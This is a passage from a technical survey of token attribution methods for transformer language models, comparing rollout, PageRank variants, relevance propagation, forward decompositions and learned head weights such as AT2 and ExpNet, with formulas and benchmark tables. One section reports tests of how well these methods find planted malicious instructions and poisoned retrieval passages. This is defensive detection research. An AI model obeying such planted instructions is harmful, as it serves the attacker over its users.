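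The PR-XAI tables leave out maximum flow, although two of the paper's three authors had developed this version. With the product as the weight, flow did much better than PageRank for the top tokens on IMDb (0.498 against 0.380) and slightly better on SST2. PageRank did better on Yelp, Amazon reviews and news articles, but by less than 0.01 each time. Both methods did poorly on Yelp. In the earlier paper, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attributed this to conversational language, slang and typing errors, but the later explanation is different.

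### Random walks in decoder-only models

Azarkhalili and colleagues limit PR-XAI to encoders. They argue that causal attention lets information move only from earlier to later tokens, so later tokens would accumulate too much importance. Rollout has the opposite bias, toward the first token, because it follows attention backwards from the output. Both biases arise because the graph's edges run in only one direction.

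However, the printed algorithm does not produce such a graph, because its edges run both ways. In the three-token example, the attention each token gives adds up to 1, and the attention they receive adds up to 2.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A node in a middle layer has both sets of edges, so without jumps the three tokens would get scores in the proportions 3.1 to 1.8 to 1.1, and the first token would still score highest. The method does need a correction for position in decoders, but possibly in the opposite direction from the one its authors expect.

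*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) applies a random walk to a single attention matrix, using the attention weights as the probabilities of moving from one token to another. Its TokenRank score is the share of time the walk spends at each token in the long run, with random jumps added, as in PageRank, to ensure a unique answer. Unlike rollout, TokenRank applies the same matrix repeatedly instead of moving to the next layer. It measures which tokens are important within one head or layer, not which tokens led to a given output.

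Causal attention is a hard case for this approach too. Without jumps, a walk on the example's attention matrix eventually reaches the first token and stays there. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the scores are about 0.83, 0.11 and 0.05. Erel and colleagues show that adding the identity matrix only slows the walk and leaves the long-run result unchanged, whereas in rollout, which has a fixed number of layers, the residual's share can reverse the ranking.

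Erel and colleagues tested TokenRank on image models, which have no causal mask. They blocked attention to the highest-ranked patches in turn and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. TokenRank scored 0.26 on a standard vision transformer, compared with 0.27 for adding up the attention each patch receives. On DINOv2, the scores were 0.64 and 0.71. Including indirect attention therefore improved the ranking in these models, but only slightly in the standard vision transformer.

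Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, show that PageRank can be useful in decoder-only models if the jumps counteract the drift. They aim to save memory by discarding the stored keys and values of tokens the model is unlikely to need. The jumps in their method favour recent tokens, the walk takes a limited number of steps, and the final score includes the length of each token's value vector. The method also keeps the attention sinks regardless of their scores. On a set of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.35 with all keys and values in memory. When Kim and Park discarded 90 percent of them, it scored 36.88 with their method and between 33.23 and 35.79 with five others. With Gemma-3-12B, however, their method scored 35.82, below the best competing method's 38.39. These tests reward keeping tokens that may be useful later, so they don't show whether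 the same scores would identify the tokens behind a particular prediction.

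## Passing relevance backwards with a fixed total

Rollout and related methods reduce each layer to a table of weights between tokens and then combine the tables. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, instead starts from the target's score. This is usually its logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. LRP divides this score among the units of the layer below, then divides each share among the units one layer further down, and so on until it reaches the embeddings. A token's relevance is the sum of the shares given to the numbers in its embedding. The shares in every layer should add up to the same total, a property called conservation.

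### The basic rule

Suppose unit $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the standard rule for its inputs as

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. The fraction is a transition weight between two units. It follows from the model's activations and the chosen rule, with no separate training.

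The table shows how a unit with two inputs, no bias and a relevance of 8 passes that relevance on:

| Contributions of the inputs | $\epsilon$ | Relevance of the inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 6 and 2 | 8 |
| 3 and −2 | 0 | 24 and −16 | 8 |
| 3 and −2.9 | 0 | 240 and −232 | 8 |
| 3 and −2.9 | 0.1 | 120 and −116 | 4 |

When the contributions have opposite signs, the shares can be much larger than the amount divided. The stabilising term limits this, but it absorbs part of the total. In practice $\epsilon$ is far smaller than 0.1 and absorbs very little. The biases $b_j$ also receive a share, so the token scores add up exactly to the logit only in a model without biases.

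An activation function in the feed-forward block has one input and one output, so it passes its relevance on unchanged. For layer normalisation, LRP treats the divisor as a constant, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in their layer weights. Doubling a vector barely changes its normalised version, so the usual linear approximation would wrongly assign more than 99 percent of the relevance to a constant term instead of the vector.

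Arras and colleagues prove that, at least when $\epsilon$ is zero, these rules give the same result as a simpler calculation, which freezes certain quantities in the network, such as the divisors, and then multiplies each input by its gradient. Choosing an LRP rule therefore means choosing what to freeze. The calculation needs one forward and one backward pass, whatever the length of the prompt.

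### Tokens that supply content and tokens that direct attention

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For one number in a head's output, $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ the value from position $j$. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, freezes the attention weights and gives all the relevance to the values:

$$R(v_j) = \frac{\alpha_j v_j}{o}\,R(o).$$

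Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, divide each term equally between the value and the attention weight. They then pass the weight's half back through the softmax to the scores $s_j$, which come from comparing the query with the keys:

$$R(s_j) = s_j\Bigl(R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_k R(\alpha_k)\Bigr).$$

Finally, they divide $R(s_j)$ equally between the query and the key.

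In the prompt "Lena's boat is in Bergen and her car is in Oslo. Lena's boat is in", a head at the last position might use the second "boat" to form its query and then copy the value from "Bergen". "Bergen" supplies the content and "boat" directs attention to it. Both are pivotal, because the answer would be "Oslo" if the second sentence were about the car. CP-LRP passes no relevance to "boat" through this head, although "boat" can still receive relevance by other routes.

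Suppose the head chooses between "Bergen" and "Oslo" with scores of 2 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If only the value from "Bergen" supports the target, with values of 1 and 0, the output is 0.88:

| | Bergen | boat | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Drop in output when the token's vectors become zero | 0.88 | 0.38 | – |

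AttnLRP gives "boat" some relevance but far too little, and the shortfall grows as attention becomes sharper. If the score for "Bergen" is 10, the relevance of "boat" falls to about 0.0001, although removing its query would still halve the output. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient vanishes when an attention weight approaches 1, and that relevance then flows through the values much as in CP-LRP. AttnLRP therefore gives the least credit for directing attention in the heads whose attention is most concentrated on a single token.

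The constant term also means that AttnLRP doesn't preserve the total relevance among the tokens. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax whose inputs are all zero still outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ positions, so part of its output can't be attributed to any input.

AttnLRP did better in their removal tests, which set token embeddings to zero one after another and measured the area between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant tokens first. With Llama-2-7B, AttnLRP had an area of 2.50 on IMDb and 10.93 for predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, against 1.72 and 7.85 for CP-LRP. Attention rollout scored −0.64 and −3.49, worse than random scores. On question answering with Mixtral 8x7B, AttnLRP's top token lay within the marked answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP.

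Attention accounts for only part of this advantage. The feed-forward blocks of Llama and Mixtral also multiply two quantities, and the CP-LRP baseline freezes one of them. When Achtibat and colleagues applied their rules only in the attention layers, the IMDb result rose from 1.72 to 2.09, about half the full improvement. For Mixtral, the attention rules raised accuracy from 50 to 70 percent, and the rest of the gain came from the feed-forward blocks and the softmax that assigns tokens to them. On Flan-T5-XL, which has none of these extra products, the two methods were nearly equal, at 94 and 91 percent.

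### Comparison with leave-one-out effects

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared both methods with leave-one-out effects at the BlackboxNLP workshop. They used BERT-base classifiers for the movie reviews of SST and IMDb, and calculated the correlation between each method's scores and the effects of masking single tokens on the logit of the predicted label. They also removed tokens cumulatively, in blocks of 16 for IMDb, and measured the gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves:

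| Method | SST, correlation | IMDb, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDb, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agreed much better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out effects on SST, but the two were about equal on IMDb. In the removal test, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP did slightly better on IMDb. One reason CP-LRP does well here may be that a word like "dull" is itself evidence for a sentiment label, so little depends on tokens that only direct attention.

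On IMDb, the leave-one-out ranking's removal gap was less than half that of either LRP method. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so low agreement with leave-one-out effects on them is weak evidence against an attribution method.

You and colleagues then replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in some layers only:

| Layers with frozen attention weights | SST, correlation | IMDb, correlation |
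|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that passing relevance through the softmax does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, since freezing the last six layers worked slightly better than freezing all twelve, but the IMDb results do not. On IMDb, freezing the first seven to nine layers worked best, and freezing only the last two made agreement worse than AttnLRP's. The experiment also can't isolate the softmax's effect, because freezing the attention weights also removes the equal split between weights and values.

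### Relevance for position

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that these methods overlook word order. Some models add a position vector to each embedding, and the basic rule can divide relevance between the two. Llama and many other current models instead rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In each layer, Bakish and colleagues assign half the relevance of each rotated query and half that of each rotated key to the rotation for its position. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance on its embedding and on its position in all layers.

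To show why this is needed, they construct a small model in which attention depends only on distance and the values are constants. Standard LRP gives both tokens a score of zero. That is correct for the tokens' content, since changing the words doesn't change the output, but it leaves out the relevance of their positions, which do affect the output.

The gains were small. Adding positional relevance to AttnLRP raised the main score, where higher is better, from 0.779 to 0.796 for Llama-2-7B on IMDb. For Llama-3-8B, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on Wikipedia text. Positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP alone, scoring 0.771, 0.374 and 0.557 respectively.

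It isn't clear that position explains the improvement. A token's positional relevance comes from its queries and keys, so it also reflects how much the token helps direct attention, which AttnLRP tends to underestimate. The improvement also depended on the separate, positive-only sums for each layer. Without them, the IMDb result fell to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP.

### Dividing the vectors on the way forward

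DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023), the successor to GlobEnc, instead divides the model's vectors during the forward pass. Each position holds one component per input token, and these components add up to the position's vector. At the start, a token's component is its full embedding at its own position and zero everywhere else. Unlike rollout, DecompX doesn't reduce the components to single numbers after each layer, so contributions in opposite directions can still cancel later.

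Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, extend the idea to generative models. They freeze the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the activations of the feed-forward neurons. Attention and normalisation then act on each component separately. For a neuron, they calculate how much each token's component contributes to its input, $a_m$, and give token $m$ the share

$$\frac{\exp(a_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(a_{m'})}$$

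of the neuron's output. At the end, they multiply each component by the output vector of the target token, which divides the logit exactly.

This exponential division gives very different results from LRP's proportional one. Suppose three tokens contribute 2, −1 and 0 to a neuron that outputs 1. LRP gives them 2, −1 and 0, while DePass gives them about 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. Under DePass, the token that lowered the neuron's output gets a positive share, and the token that contributed nothing gets a larger one. If one token contributes 2 and 1,999 others contribute nothing, the first gets only 0.4 percent. Taken literally, the formula also gives shares to tokens that come later in the text and can't have affected the neuron.

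The main test of DePass used short prompts, where this dilution is mild. These included factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and sentences where the model must name the right person. Masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered Llama-2-13B's probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by gradient-based and attention-based methods. When Hong and colleagues instead kept only each method's top-ranked tokens, all the methods performed similarly, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. They didn't test any version of LRP, so the experiment can't show which way of dividing the neurons is better.

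Hong and colleagues also used DePass to trace an internal signal instead of the output. They trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content in the model's vectors, then identified the input tokens that contributed to that signal. False information in the prompt lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on factual questions from 57.5 to 10.2 percent. Masking the tokens that DePass identified raised it to 43.1 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for an earlier method that masks tokens whose own vectors look untruthful. On another benchmark, TruthfulQA, the earlier method did better for both Qwen2 models tested.

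ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a division of the logit with the layer weights of ALTI. Because of the residual connections, the final vector is a sum of what each attention block and each feed-forward block added to it. ALTI-Logit divides each attention block's contribution among the positions it came from and uses the ALTI weights to trace these shares to the input tokens. It leaves the contributions of the feed-forward blocks undivided. Apart from biases,

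$$\text{logit} = \sum_t R_t + \sum_\ell F_\ell,$$

where $R_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $F_\ell$ the contribution of the feed-forward block in layer $\ell$. The total stays fixed, but part of it never reaches a token.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with LRP on about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, used only sentences where the model chose correctly, and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. Their LRP baseline freezes the attention weights, so the table lists it as CP-LRP:

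| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

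ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. One possible cause is the product in Llama's feed-forward blocks, which AttnLRP splits and GPT-2 lacks. Another is the attention sink at the first token. In the examples from Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave both this token and the subject high scores.

The results in the table also depend heavily on the rules. Gradient × input did no better than random scores on GPT-2 small, while CP-LRP, the same calculation with a few quantities held constant, found the subject 74 percent of the time.

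This is an alignment test, but a fairly good one for faithfulness, because the subject determines the correct verb form and agreeing with the nearest noun would often give the wrong one. It still depends on correct annotations. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in each sentence, which isn't always the subject of the tested verb. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure based on the subject's rank.

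The sign of the scores was much less informative. When Arras and colleagues counted a token as evidence if its score was positive, all three methods that divide the logit did worse than random.

### Whether a fixed total makes the scores faithful

Conserving total relevance does little to determine how it is divided among tokens. If a logit of 10 depends entirely on one of five tokens, giving each token 2 preserves the total just as well as giving all 10 to the right one. Achtibat and colleagues accept this point and require a faithful division to approximate the original function in addition to conserving the total. Proponents of LRP still often present conservation as a reason to trust it. Bakish and colleagues, for example, criticise earlier methods for violating conservation by leaving out position.

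Applying the same division rule at every step can give different scores depending on how the program groups its operations. You and colleagues use the example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives an output of 24. If the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, dividing relevance equally at each multiplication gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. You and colleagues also trained two small image classifiers that compute the same function but group their matrix products differently. The classifiers' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, while their leave-one-out effects were identical. These classifiers had no softmax, which prevents this regrouping in a standard transformer. The issue is still relevant to tools such as the one in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which applies LRP to the graph of operations that the software records.

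The softmax has a similar ambiguity. Adding the same number to all its inputs leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the scores of 2 and 0 in the example with "Bergen" and "Oslo" could just as well be 10 and 8. The relevance AttnLRP assigns to the two scores would then change from 0.105 and 0 to 0.525 and −0.420. The sum is 0.105 in both cases, but with scores of 10 and 8, "Oslo" seems to oppose the answer.

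Enforcing conservation can also make the scores worse. Achtibat and colleagues tried two softmax rules that strictly preserve the total, on a question about a 1922 Everest expedition. The relevance values reached around $10^{15}$ in both the positive and negative directions and looked like random noise, whereas those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. Methods that don't enforce conservation can do well. AttnLRP lets a constant term absorb relevance, and Bakish and colleagues discard everything negative from their final scores. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) follows relevance only through the attention heads it identifies as important.

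Conservation also conflicts with leave-one-out effects, which need not add up to the output when inputs interact. In the product above, these effects sum to 72, so relevance scores that sum to 24 cannot all match them.

A fixed total is still useful for finding programming errors, and it puts the scores on the scale of the logit. But a token that adds 3 to the logit of every word in the vocabulary gets a score of 3 without changing any of the probabilities. Explaining the difference between two logits, as Arras and colleagues did, removes such contributions.

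CP-LRP has a stronger justification than the fact that it conserves relevance. Freezing the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input makes the logit a sum of token contributions and biases. Setting a token's embedding to zero in this frozen network lowers the logit by exactly the token's CP-LRP score, provided $\epsilon$ is zero. The scores are therefore exact for the frozen network, but it is an open question how far the real network departs from it when a token is removed. When a prompt repeats a fact, CP-LRP assigns relevance to the copy whose content reached the answer, unlike leave-one-out effects. But it assigns none for directing attention, because the attention weights are frozen.

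## Weights learned from ablations or from annotations

Rollout, relevance propagation and the layer weights follow fixed formulas. Researchers can instead learn from data how much to rely on each attention head, if they have examples of what the scores should be. Some take these examples from the measured effects of removing (ablating) parts of the input, and others from words that annotators marked as evidence.

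### What equal averaging hides

A plain average over heads gives a head that attends to punctuation as much weight as one that attends to the answer. Suppose a model reads "Lena's boat is in Bergen." and is then asked where the boat is. Head 1 gives 0.7 of its attention to "Bergen", 0.2 to "boat" and 0.1 to the full stop. Head 2 gives 0.05 to "Bergen", 0.05 to "boat" and 0.9 to the full stop. Removing "Bergen" lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 4, removing "boat" lowers them by 1, and removing the full stop changes nothing. These effects are additive.

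| Coefficients of heads 1 and 2 | Bergen | boat | full stop | Correlation with ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.635 | 0.185 | 0.180 | 0.96 |
| 1 and −0.1 | 0.695 | 0.195 | 0.010 | 0.999 |

The last column compares the sum of the kept tokens' scores with the log-odds of the answer across all eight ways of keeping or removing the three tokens. Averaging the heads equally ranks the full stop first, while coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 rank "Bergen" first. A slightly negative coefficient for head 2 works even better because it cancels head 1's attention to the full stop.

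The problem can get worse with more heads. According to *DySCO* (2026), retrieval heads, which copy words from earlier in the text, typically make up less than 5 percent of a model's heads. If 5 heads in 100 behaved like head 1 and the rest like head 2, the average would be 0.08 for "Bergen" and 0.86 for the full stop.

*AttnTrace* (2025), which traces outputs back to passages in the prompt, suggests that models may use full stops and other attention sinks to collect information about the whole sentence. Attention to a full stop could then point to the right sentence but the wrong token.

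### From ContextCite to AT2

AT2 builds on *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which learns a new set of scores for every prompt. *ContextCite* removes a random subset of the sentences, half of them on average, and records the probability of the model's original response. After repeating this many times, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sentences remain. Each sentence's coefficient is its attribution score. A penalty on large coefficients sets many of them to zero, which suits prompts where only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 rounds of random removal were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

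The plain average of attention over heads came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore propose Attribution with Attention (AT2), which learns how much to rely on each head. The score of a source $s$, such as a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s),$$

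where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, summed over its tokens and averaged over the tokens of the generated text. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are all that AT2 learns, one per head, or 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Training works as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt and record how much each head attends to each source.
2. Hide each source with probability one half, by blocking attention to its tokens, and measure the probability $p$ of a sentence from the original response. Repeat this 32 times.
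3. For each repetition, add up the scores of the sources that are still visible.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that these sums correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the sentence.

With $n$ training examples, and $v_s^{(j)}$ equal to 1 if source $s$ is visible in repetition $j$ and 0 otherwise, the training objective is to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_j\!\left(\sum_s v_s^{(j)}\tau_s,\ \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\right),$$

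where the quantities inside the correlation belong to example $i$. The coefficients start out equal, so training begins from the plain average. To score a new prompt, AT2 needs only the attention weights and the learned coefficients.

Multiplying every coefficient by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. AT2's scores therefore rank the sources without estimating how far the probability would fall.

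The objective also affects how AT2 handles repeated evidence. Suppose two sentences state the same fact and the answer fails only when both are hidden. Scoring the two copies equally gives a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, while giving the whole score to one copy gives 0.58, even if the model used only that copy in the intact prompt. Training therefore favours heads that attend to both copies.

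### Accuracy and cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using one summarisation and three question-answering datasets. They also used AT2 to trace DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's answers back to the reasoning it writes out before answering. They compared AT2 with the plain average over heads, the size of the gradients at each token, and the ContextCite procedure with 32 to 256 ablations per example.

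One measure was the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other was the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat the plain average and the gradients on both. It performed about as well as ContextCite run with a substantial number of ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did poorly. Because AT2 trains on ablations and both measures use ablations, the comparison favours it over the plain average and the gradients. Still, the results show that AT2 can predict the effects of removing text from prompts outside its training data.

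Using attention limits AT2 in two ways. AT2 adds up the scores of separate sources, so it can't represent interactions between them. Attention also affects the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one the model writes. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and AT2 may give a high score to the evidence for "dog" even when the model writes "cat".

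Training AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each takes about 64,000 forward passes (runs of the network). After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. ContextCite at 32 passes per response uses as many passes as AT2's training after 2,000 responses. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through conversations with AI agents, used 64 passes per ContextCite call, which would match AT2's training after 1,000 calls. On long multi-step questions with Llama-3.1-8B, *AttnTrace* reports times of 2.1 seconds for the plain average, 2.6 for AT2 and 411 for ContextCite.

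### Pruning the context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers on HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages and the prompt contains several irrelevant ones. They let the model answer, scored the passages, kept the $k$ highest-scoring ones and had the model answer again. They measured the overlap between the model's short final answer and the reference answer, averaged over 4,000 questions.

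Pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with the plain average or with ContextCite at 32 ablations. The *ContextCite* paper had already reported gains from pruning on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, but its method required at least 32 extra passes per question.

This test is less circular than the other two because it compares answers with a reference instead of measuring the probability of the model's original response. But it favours AT2 in another way, because AT2 had trained on HotpotQA examples while ContextCite had its smallest number of ablations. Better answers also don't prove that the scores are faithful. If a misleading passage caused the first answer, a faithful method should rank that passage highly, and keeping it could preserve the mistake. A method that ignored the model and found passages relevant to the question might lead to better answers.

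### Training on marked words

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains its method, ExpNet, on words that annotators marked. ExpNet uses the last attention layer of BERT-base classifiers, which base their predictions on the final vector of BERT's classification token. For every other token, ExpNet takes the attention that each of the 12 heads passes in both directions between that token and the classification token. A small network with 16 hidden units converts these 24 numbers into a probability that an annotator would mark the token.

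The experiments covered sentiment in movie reviews (SST-2), grammatical errors (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of these tasks and tested it on the third, using only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. The table gives the F1 scores for agreement with the words that people had marked:

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
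| Best of the 12 established methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged over heads | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet has the highest F1 on all three tasks, but part of its lead comes from a difference in cut-offs. It marks every token with a probability of at least 0.5, whereas the established methods marked a fixed number of tokens, 3, 15 and 9 for the three tasks. On CoLA, 15 tokens often covered the whole sentence. Several methods therefore found every word that people had marked, but with a precision of only about 0.22, and random selection beat all of them. On SST-2, ExpNet marked about 2.3 tokens for each one that people had marked, while the best established method marked 0.8.

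ExpNet's advantage was smaller on a measure that needs no cut-off, the probability that a marked token outranks an unmarked one. ExpNet scored above 0.7 on every task and was best on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods scored slightly higher on CoLA and HateXplain. Its learned weights therefore improved the selection of tokens more clearly than their ranking.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the words in the SST-2 and CoLA training examples, while people marked those in HateXplain and in all three test sets. For the HateXplain test, ExpNet had therefore trained only on words marked by Claude.

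Mihaila didn't test faithfulness, citing the known problems with removal tests, and accepts that ExpNet's explanations reflect the annotators' reasoning and are not the ground truth.

### When a model uses the wrong cue

Ablations and annotations provide different training signals when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Suppose most reviews in its training data that mention Spielberg are positive. For "A Spielberg film with moving performances", the classifier predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.95. Masking "Spielberg" lowers this to 0.55, while masking "moving", the word annotators mark, lowers it only to 0.93.

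Suppose one head attends mainly to names and another to words that express emotion. Training on ablations raises the coefficient of the head that attends to names, so "Spielberg" ranks first, which reveals the shortcut. Training on annotations raises the coefficient of the other head, so "moving" ranks first. This matches the annotations but wrongly suggests that the classifier relied on the description of the performances. Using only correct predictions, as Mihaila does, wouldn't prevent this error, because the shortcut leads to the right label here.

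Agreement with annotators may be the better goal when checking whether a statement is true. The *ContextCite* paper distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds what caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds what supports it. A passage can support an answer without influencing it if the model already learned the fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* examines this by comparing models before and after fine-tuning on relevant documents. For Llama 3 8B, the rankings from four context attribution methods, including ContextCite, overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical.

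The paper treats this change as a failure because the passages still support the answer just as well. But a model that has learned a fact depends less on reading it, so scores that measure dependence should change. AT2 was not among the four methods, but it trains on the same kind of effect, so it would probably also undervalue evidence that the model already knows.

### Transfer to other tasks and models

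Learned weights save work only if they remain useful beyond their training data. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, AT2 did about as well after training on a general dataset as after training on the task itself. For summarisation and question answering, this is fairly weak evidence of transfer, because the general dataset contained both tasks. The reasoning model was a harder case, because its general training set consisted of problems in law, logic and mathematics, while one of its test sets asked for opinions on global issues. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were sentences.

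*AttnTrace* tested AT2 on attacks, using Llama-3.1-8B. In the first three rows of the table, a malicious instruction appears five times in a long context. In the last three, an attacker has planted five false passages in a collection from which the system retrieves 50 for each question. Each method selects five pieces of text, and the table gives the fraction that were malicious:

| Dataset | Plain average | AT2 | AttnTrace |
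|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

AT2 beat the plain average at finding instructions but did worse at finding false passages. *AttnTrace* attributes AT2's weaker results to learned heads that don't transfer well and to attention that spreads over several malicious texts. That spreading also affects the plain average, so it can't easily explain why AT2 scored lower. Poor transfer is a more plausible explanation, but confirming it would require training AT2 on examples with false passages.

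AttnTrace weights all heads equally and performed best on all six datasets. It averages attention over only the five tokens in each text that receive the most, and repeats the calculation on random subsets of the texts. For finding whole passages, how a method combines tokens can therefore matter more than learned head weights.

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) suggests why some transfer is possible. It examined 50 linguistic phenomena in four translation models and four language directions, and found that some heads helped across language directions and, in some cases, across phenomena. Some heads also appeared to have redundant functions. If two heads attend to the same tokens, AT2 can divide the coefficient between them in many ways without changing any score, so a head's coefficient does not reliably measure its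 importance.

Attention can also help find supporting evidence, which AT2 is not trained to do. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) compared citations chosen from attention with those that models write themselves. On two transfer datasets, attention improved results by an average of at least 10 percent in relative terms. It partly failed when the answer required complex reasoning or was short and not found word for word in the source.

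Coefficients don't carry over directly from one model to another, because head 5 in layer 12 may do different things in different models. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, but in Llama-3.1-8B they are spread more evenly. ExpNet's transfer between tasks avoids this problem because all three classifiers are fine-tuned from the same BERT model. AT2's page on PyPI, the Python package index, offers ready-made coefficients for a few popular models, and users of any other model have to train their own.

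## Using transition weights to scale other signals

AT2 and ExpNet learn how to combine attention weights, but attention is still the only signal they use to score a token. Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA), which Pramanik and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a transition weight to multiply two other measures of importance. For an input token $x_i$ and a target $x_T$, the score is

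$$\text{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ is the transition weight, $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability around the token's embedding, and $I_i$ measures the effect of masking the token. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the two signals, and both are 0.5 in the main experiments.

### The transition weight

$M$ combines attention rollout with the lengths of the value vectors:

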